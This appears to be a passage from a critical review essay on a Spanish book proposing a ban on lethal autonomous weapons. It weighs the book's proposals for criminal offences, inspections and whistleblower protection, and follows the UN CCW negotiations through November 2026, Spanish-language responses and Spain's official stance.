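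A ban on autonomy would be unusually hard to verify, because the same drone can wait for an operator's approval or fire without it, depending on its software. An inspector who examined the code could not be sure that the drone would still be running it the next day. Investigators might learn more after an attack if the treaty required armies to record who approved each target, but Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez do not propose this.

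### Research as a crime

Martínez Quirante proposes a new offence of "conspiracy to commit genocide", or targeted killing, "through synthetic beings with independence". It would cover experimenting with and creating LAWS with strong AI for non-defensive purposes. She argues that American law has long punished conspiracies to fix prices or divide up a market, so it should impose even harsher penalties for a conspiracy that could upset the balance of the state. She adds that any democracy that fails to create such offences flagrantly violates its own constitution, but she cites no constitution that requires them.

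Most of the proposal's problems come from the word "genocide". Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, the crime requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. An engineer who works on target recognition for a salary has no such intent, however dangerous the result. Rodríguez Álvarez appeals to the treaty of the International Criminal Court, but that treaty contains no separate offence of conspiracy to commit genocide. Martínez Quirante also relies on the Nuremberg tribunal, where the judges accepted conspiracy only as a charge of planning aggressive war. Legislators could create an offence of building prohibited weapons, as many have done for chemical weapons, and it would be easier to prove if they left genocide out of the definition.

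Dual use makes even this simpler offence difficult to prove. A network that finds people in aerial video can guide a rescue team or a bomb, and teams developing it for either purpose would do identical work for most of the project. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove the purpose from contracts, test plans and emails, which employees are best placed to supply.

### Inspectors on the nuclear model

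Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez model inspection on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Martínez Quirante points to the agency's Nobel Peace Prize as proof of its success. She also anticipates that a government might split a project among several laboratories so that none of them appears to be building a weapon, and she proposes an administrative audit to link the separate parts.

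But IAEA inspectors can look for enriched uranium or plutonium, which every nuclear bomb needs and which are scarce, hard to make and detectable in tiny traces. Code has none of these properties, and an engineer can copy it in seconds. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. The proposed prohibition would need all five to accept inspection of their own military research, which the IAEA has never needed from them.

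The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Martínez Quirante mentions only in a footnote, would have been a better model. Chemistry is dual-use, so the chemical weapons treaty bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, requires states to declare certain chemicals and plants, and provides for inspections of civilian factories. An AI treaty could also require declarations, perhaps for military test ranges and large weapons programmes, but it would still miss a small team adapting a commercial drone.

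### Compliance, whistleblowers and Project Maven

Martínez Quirante wants companies to detect prohibited research themselves, because outsiders would struggle to find it. The law would require them to appoint compliance officers and set up internal or external channels for complaints, and would protect employees who report illegal work. In a footnote, she suggests that the United Nations could find new jobs for scientists who report such work. This is the book's most practical proposal, because any parliament can adopt it without waiting for a treaty, and it produces the evidence of purpose that prosecutors need in dual-use cases.

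American nuclear operators founded an institute to raise their own standards after the Three Mile Island accident, and operators worldwide did something similar after Chernobyl, but she concedes that Fukushima showed the limits of self-regulation. The epilogue adds the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which official controls failed too. Another weakness of the proposal is that it would work mainly in democracies. An engineer in an authoritarian state has no independent court to protect her, and even in a democracy, secrecy laws may forbid an employee on a classified project from reporting it.

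Google's withdrawal from Project Maven was her most hopeful example. She reports that Google had promised an ethics policy ruling out military uses of AI. The principles it published in June 2018 were narrower. Google said it would not design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. In February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance.

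Maven continued without Google, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, became its main contractor. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began that February. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

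The protest therefore changed one company's conduct for about seven years but did not stop the programme. That is an achievement for a protest with a few thousand signatures, but the outcome supports Martínez Quirante's demand for binding rules much better than her hope that companies will discipline themselves. Her other example of a boycott went better. In spring 2018, researchers threatened to stop working with KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms manufacturer. She writes as if the boycott were ongoing, but the researchers had called it off in April, after the university promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

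Maven also exposes a gap in Rodríguez Álvarez's proposal that companies obtain users' explicit consent before using their data for military algorithms. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez write that Google needed images that military drones had collected. Google's customers had nothing to consent to, and a foreign army was surveilling the people in the images. Where a company does use customers' data, an auditor could check its consent records, but general-purpose models make this difficult. A company may train a model on photographs for a shopping service years before an army adapts the model, and one person's pictures are hard to remove once training is finished.

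### Why the United Nations

Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez see the United Nations as a place where law develops through constant contact between officials, experts and campaigners. They take this idea from the jurist José Álvarez, who studies international organisations as law-makers, and from Anne-Marie Slaughter, who calls the people involved "the new diplomats". They believe this process leads to solutions that let every state feel it has won. They also argue that all states are hostages to one another's mistakes, as nuclear operators were after Chernobyl, so each has an interest in preventing anyone from building lethal autonomous weapons in secret.

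This is a fair description of how a lot of technical regulation comes about, and ICRAC's own work is an example. But their models of cooperation are weaker than they suppose. They cite the Kyoto climate protocol, which the United States never ratified, and the International Space Station, which required no partner to give up a weapon. The hostage argument also holds only if states fear an accident more than falling behind, and Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez themselves say that the great powers are moving towards acting alone.

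In the foreword, Sharkey says the obstacle is that every CCW state has the same right to vote and to veto. The conference decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Martínez Quirante later reports that France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States have expressly refused to negotiate a treaty on fully autonomous weapons. All five belong to the CCW, so the proposed ban could not succeed there unless all five governments changed their minds, though neither author draws that conclusion.

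Sharkey is too generous about China. He writes that 26 states had joined the call for a protocol to prohibit autonomous weapons and that Austria and China were the latest. The campaign also counted 26, but it listed China with a qualification. In April 2018, China had supported a ban only on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which left it free to develop and produce them. It also described these weapons very narrowly, as systems that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn beyond human expectations. That description is close to Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez's LIWS, and it excludes practically everything an army would want to buy. The epilogue's list prohibits research and development and doesn't mention use, so it hardly overlaps with China's position.

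### Thirteen years of talks

States agreed in November 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The review conference of December 2016 created the Group of Governmental Experts, as set out in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez describe themselves as members of this group through ICRAC, but the group's members are states, and organisations such as ICRAC attend as observers. They also write in a footnote that both of the group's 2017 meetings were cancelled for lack of money, but only the August meeting was. Their epilogue quotes a speech from the November meeting.

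The group had to report to the next review conference, in December 2021, but "it was not possible for the group to develop and agree" on a report, according to the chair, quoted in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*. The conference still extended the talks and told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In November 2023 states changed the task to formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls a "carefully crafted formula". The wording allowed governments for and against a treaty to work on the same text.

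Supporters of a treaty also turned to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. On 22 December 2023 the Assembly passed resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and his report of July 2024 is reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 GA1HS Study Guide* (2025). Resolution 79/62, of 2 December 2024, passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York the following May. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had voted for the first resolution, joined Russia in opposing the third. None of these resolutions is binding or opens negotiations on a treaty.

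In Geneva, the expert group's Dutch chair was meanwhile revising a "rolling text". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Like the Red Cross definition, this covers much more than LIWS and applies whether or not the purpose is defensive.

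In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A United Nations transcript records the group's chair later telling a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to start negotiating. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down.

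### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. At the conference's midpoint, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for a binding instrument at 98 states, a large majority of the CCW's nearly 130 members. This figure is not directly comparable with the 26 states listed in 2018, because that list recorded support for a complete ban, and a state can support binding rules without wanting one.

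In Løvold's account, a clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states even supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, after objections, all the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, although few delegates seemed to know what that was. During the night it was reduced to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three they had been removed.

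States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". In 2021 their wording was to elaborate possible measures, and the change to an instrument is the only advance in five years. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Because the new process also requires consensus, either country can block a binding text again.

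The veto that Sharkey described in 2018 therefore worked as he said it could. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, a group of governments negotiated a separate treaty, which opened for signature in 1997 and was eventually joined by more than 160 states. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and since 2025 several of Russia's neighbours have left, saying they need mines for defence. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could be as strict as Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez wish, but it would probably not bind the governments whose weapons worry them most.

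## How Spanish-language writers have responded

The book appears to have had no independent reviews, and its clearest citations come from its own authors. In *Ante el abismo del Armamento Autónomo* (2021), Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez cited it as their source for placing autonomous weapons among the AI systems that act like humans. *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas*, from the Spanish foundation FUHEM, instead refers readers to a 2019 report on armed and autonomous drones that Rodríguez Álvarez wrote with three colleagues for the Centre Delàs, a peace research centre in Barcelona.

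### What the authors changed

The most detailed response to the book is its authors' own revision, *Towards a New AI Race* (Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2019), which the legal publisher Aranzadi published in English within a year. It keeps Sharkey's foreword and most of the technical account, and adds sections on myths about AI, women in disarmament talks and very small drones.

They also reversed their claim about the Saudi drone, the Saqr-1. In 2018 they called it a true LAWS without meaningful human control, and in 2019 they put it among LAWS "with significant human control". This is closer to the facts, but it contradicts the book, which still defines LAWS by the lack of such control. They kept the other mistakes about the strike, including the UNICEF summer camp. The translation also introduced an error into a sentence that had contrasted defensive AWS with lethal LAWS. It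 now contrasts "the LAWS and the laws" and describes the LAWS as the defensive ones.

The English version barely keeps the term LIWS. In the Spanish introduction, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez had made introducing the new name one of their aims. In the English introduction, they mention lethal independent weapons as something that could arise in "a theoretical scenario" with strong AI, and add that the real threat is already here. They had considered an intelligence explosion highly unlikely in the short and medium term, and now they say the same of the long term. They also suspect that people use the idea as an excuse for putting AI everywhere and for deceiving the public about what it can do. On the next page, however, they repeat Tegmark's view that there is no fundamental reason why machines could not become as smart as people.

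By 2021, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez were dismissing the intelligence explosion as an interesting theoretical exercise that does not fit material reality. The timing was unlucky, since general-purpose models then improved faster than most people expected. Still, dropping general AI was sensible, because most of their argument did not depend on it.

Unfortunately, the 2021 chapter drops the term "independent weapon" but uses its three marks to define lethal autonomous weapons in general. A footnote credits the list to the Arizona State University website that hosted Roff's project, which the Spanish book had not credited for it. If a lethal autonomous weapon must be able to change its own goals, the Harpy does not qualify, and a treaty with this definition would prohibit almost nothing that armies own. China's narrow 2018 description has the same defect.

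The 2021 chapter also contradicts the claim that uncontrolled LAWS already exist. In it, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez write that all 256 systems in the Future of Life Institute's census have, or can have, human control at some point. They keep the ambiguous phrase "or should depend".

In 2021, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez clearly improved one part of their argument. Instead of relying on revocable delegation, they said that the state can never delegate the decision about whom to kill. This position covers robots that deviate from their instructions and also weapons that follow them, such as the Harpy.

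### Myths and pocket drones

In *El lado oscuro de la Inteligencia artificial*, an article for the Catalan journal *IDEES*, Martínez Quirante, Rodríguez and Peralta argue against the beliefs that engineers can code morality into a machine and that AI is fairer and more reliable than people. As evidence, they report that only 5 per cent of the identifications in British police trials of facial recognition were correct.

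They call this an average error of 95 per cent, which is misleading because the figure measures how many alarms were false, not how many faces the software misread. If one person in a crowd of 10,000 is wanted and the software wrongly flags one innocent face in a thousand, it will raise about ten false alarms for every true one, although it is right about 99.9 per cent of the innocent people. This strengthens their case, because a drone looking for a few fighters in a town would have the same problem. Even if it scored high for accuracy in testing, most of the people it picked could be civilians.

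The same article ranks dignity above life. Martínez Quirante and colleagues reason that even a civilised society may carry out legal executions, but that these must not violate dignity. If dignity did rank above life, the book would have a premise it needs against Arkin, because a robot that saved lives could still be unacceptable. But the example shows only that the law sometimes permits killing and sets conditions on how the state does it, not that violating dignity is worse than additional deaths.

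Their most alarming prediction develops the remarks on guns at the end of Martínez Quirante's chapter. They argue that the UN talks concentrate on large military weapons, while the real danger is a lethal "pocket drone" that a citizen buys for protection, perhaps under the Second Amendment. (They list the Reaper among the large LAWS here, although both books class it as semi-autonomous.) The fear of small, cheap drones is reasonable, but the CCW governs armed conflict, so even a perfect protocol would not stop a householder from owning one. Preventing that would require national gun laws and perhaps export controls.

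Martínez Quirante was still making the case in June 2026, when the Spanish broadcaster RTVE interviewed her at a security seminar in Toledo. The headline of Requena's interview, *Roser Martínez* (2026), is her remark that data is the new oil of war. The *IDEES* article had already described data as more valuable than oil. According to the introduction to the Portuguese version, RTP's *Os dados são o novo petróleo da guerra, dos drones, dos algoritmos* (2026), she worries that lethal autonomous weapons will end up making decisions independently of humans. This is the idea behind LIWS, although the abbreviation has fallen out of use.

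Asked how far the revolution in military AI would go, she answered that it has no limits, and that governments, armed forces and police can act freely only where rules define what they may do. She also called technology positive and praised the Spanish companies Indra and GTD as market leaders. Her tone is much friendlier to industry than in 2018, when she wanted to treat some weapons research as evidence of a criminal conspiracy, though someone can praise a defence company and still want to ban some of what it might build.

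### Is existing law enough?

Other Spanish-language writers have worked on the same problems, but nothing suggests that they were replying to the book. Many ask whether existing humanitarian law can deal with autonomous weapons. The subtitle of *La inteligencia artificial aplicada a la robótica en los conflictos armados*, by the Argentine jurist Porcelli, refers to the "(in)sufficiency" of the law's standards. *El Derecho Internacional Humanitario ante los desafiantes sistemas de armas autónomas*, a study in the *Anuario Español de Derecho Internacional*, also raises the question of whether the framework is sufficient in its subtitle.

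Escriña (2025), in *Hacia un marco ético para las guerras algorítmicas*, says these weapons are hard to regulate because of an international legal vacuum and competition between powers. "Vacuum" is too strong, since international law still requires an army that uses an autonomous weapon to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Molinero Martínez (2025) is more accurate in *Del codi al comandament*, written for the yearbook of CIDOB, a Barcelona research centre. She says the existing legal framework for AI is partial and insufficient. She also wants policymakers to learn the vocabulary of AI, because they cannot negotiate suitable rules without it.

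The best argument against a new treaty is that existing law already applies to every weapon. If a machine cannot tell a farmer from a soldier, a commander who sends it into a village already breaks the law, and a treaty would only add a definition that governments could evade. Russia made a similar argument in September 2026, when it told a UN meeting that humanitarian law fully applies and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

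The book answers with Sharkey's point that nobody can review the legality of an unpredictable weapon. FUHEM's article adds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly which people or objects it will attack, or where and when, which makes the duties of precaution and proportionality hard to meet.

This reasoning doesn't support a total ban, though. In the foreword to the English edition, Sharkey allows that autonomous weapons might comply with the law in some very narrow circumstances, such as a drone sent to fixed coordinates in place of a cruise missile. The Spanish edition omits this exception. The ICRC (2026), in a Spanish-language paper from August, likewise says the aim is to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban them all. It adds that new rules would spare developers costly redesigns, reduce their legal risks and encourage shared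 standards. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez could have used this argument, since they mostly treat companies with suspicion and as needing oversight.

FUHEM also better distinguishes missile shields from the weapons that worry campaigners. Automated defences such as these shields work within narrow limits of space and time, while autonomous weapons could operate outside those limits and learn to adapt as conditions change. An inspector could check where and how long a weapon operates much more easily than whether its owner's purpose is defensive.

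### The person at the screen

Molinero Martínez examines what happens to the people who supervise the machine, a problem the book largely neglects. She argues that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's judgement over one's own, makes people miss a system's errors and can erode commanders' ability to take moral responsibility for their decisions. She borrows the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term "moral deskilling" for this loss. If an operator has only twenty seconds to decide whether a target is correct, she writes, the margin of error will grow.

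If she is right, supervising these systems could gradually make people worse at supervising them. A treaty that required only human approval would then give less protection every year, even if armies obeyed it. The *IDEES* article mentions automation bias but wrongly credits Sharkey with the theory, which psychologists had developed in the 1990s. It does not discuss how the bias would affect the human control it demands.

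An article in Telos, the magazine of the Fundación Telefónica, is more hopeful about people and machines working together. It suggests that AI could help soldiers make faster and better decisions under pressure, and could detect drowsiness or fatigue from brain signals. But it also warns that a shot is irreversible, and that it is hard to turn back if moral objections arise while an autonomous system is operating. This warning resembles Martínez Quirante's argument about revocable delegation, but doesn't depend on a machine that refuses orders. A person who fires a bullet can't recall it either, but has usually just chosen the target. A loitering weapon may choose its target hours after launch, when the reasons for sending it no longer hold.

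### Legal limits inside the machine

Antonio Pedro Marín Martínez of the University of León considers a very different proposal in *Los Sistemas de Armas Autónomos Letales y el Derecho Internacional Humanitario*, a study of the war in Ukraine. He explores whether engineers could develop "artificial moral agents", algorithms based on humanitarian law that would control how a weapon is used, and build them into lethal autonomous weapons. The idea is close to Arkin's, and its main attraction is that a program can check every shot in a fight that moves too fast for a person to do so.

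Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez argue in reply, in their later work, that a machine has no ethics of its own and can only reproduce its programmer's. They ask whether that would be an ethics of duty or a utilitarian one, and whether it would ever develop or would stay fixed at one person's idea of right and wrong. This is a good objection to calling the software moral, but a weaker one to the software itself, because a program can refuse to fire at a hospital's coordinates without understanding what a hospital is for.

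Proportionality is the harder test. The attacker has to weigh expected civilian deaths against a military advantage that depends on the whole plan of the operation, and there is no agreed scale for comparing them. An engineer could write a number into the code, but would then be making the judgement months before the attack, without knowing anything about it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In 2018 Martínez Quirante was willing to permit research into "artificial intelligence with humanity", which is close to what Marín Martínez wants, although it fits badly with Martínez Quirante's later claim that coded morality is a myth. She and Rodríguez Álvarez also demanded legal and technical protocols that a weapon cannot ignore. A program that can only block a shot would be such a protocol, and if a person still had to choose the target, the state would not have delegated the decision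 to kill. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez would have good reason to object if an army used the program to justify removing that person.

Francisco Lamas López and Alfonso Peralta Gutiérrez apply more general principles to military AI: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. They also call for a global framework that reflects humanitarian law. Non-maleficence is an odd requirement for a weapon, so they concentrate on avoiding unintended harm. Explicability is more useful here. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez argue that it is irresponsible to let a system operate freely if nobody can reconstruct how it reached a decision. This would rule out many learning systems, but simpler ones would still have to be judged on other grounds.

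### Spain's official position

Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez quote a 2017 Spanish statement on lethal autonomous weapons, but Spain's recent statements support a more limited treaty than the one they favour. Spain joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which supported negotiations and endorsed a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the design and use of others. The statement also noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a looser phrase than the book's meaningful human control over each phase of an attack.

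Spain also hosted the third global summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña in 2026. Defence minister Margarita Robles called there for a framework focused on "ethical values", according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026) in the ministry's own magazine, Revista Española de Defensa.

In September 2026, Spain spoke at the meeting that prepared the CCW's review conference. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Spain welcomed the expert group's report without criticizing it, called its description of the weapons a landmark and said that the two-tier approach had been a Spanish priority from the beginning. For the next stage, it asked only for "the best possible mandate" within the CCW and did not repeat the call for negotiations that it had joined a year earlier.

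Several Latin American governments demanded much more. Mexico regretted that the report was weak on traceability, predictability and the prevention of bias, and wanted states to move from deliberation to negotiation. Colombia also asked for a negotiating mandate. Panama doubted the value of an expert group that would repeat ten years of discussions, and proposed cutting its meetings to at most five days if states simply renewed a similar mandate. Cuba said that no algorithm, however sophisticated, could replace the legal and ethical obligations of states and individuals. On these points, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez are closer to these governments than to their own.

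Spain also has an industrial interest in the question. In a footnote to the 2021 chapter, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez list Spain among the six countries that developed the nEUROn, an experimental combat aircraft designed to demonstrate that it could attack ground targets autonomously. A two-tier treaty could allow Spain to continue such work under restrictions, while the research ban proposed in the book's epilogue might have made it illegal.
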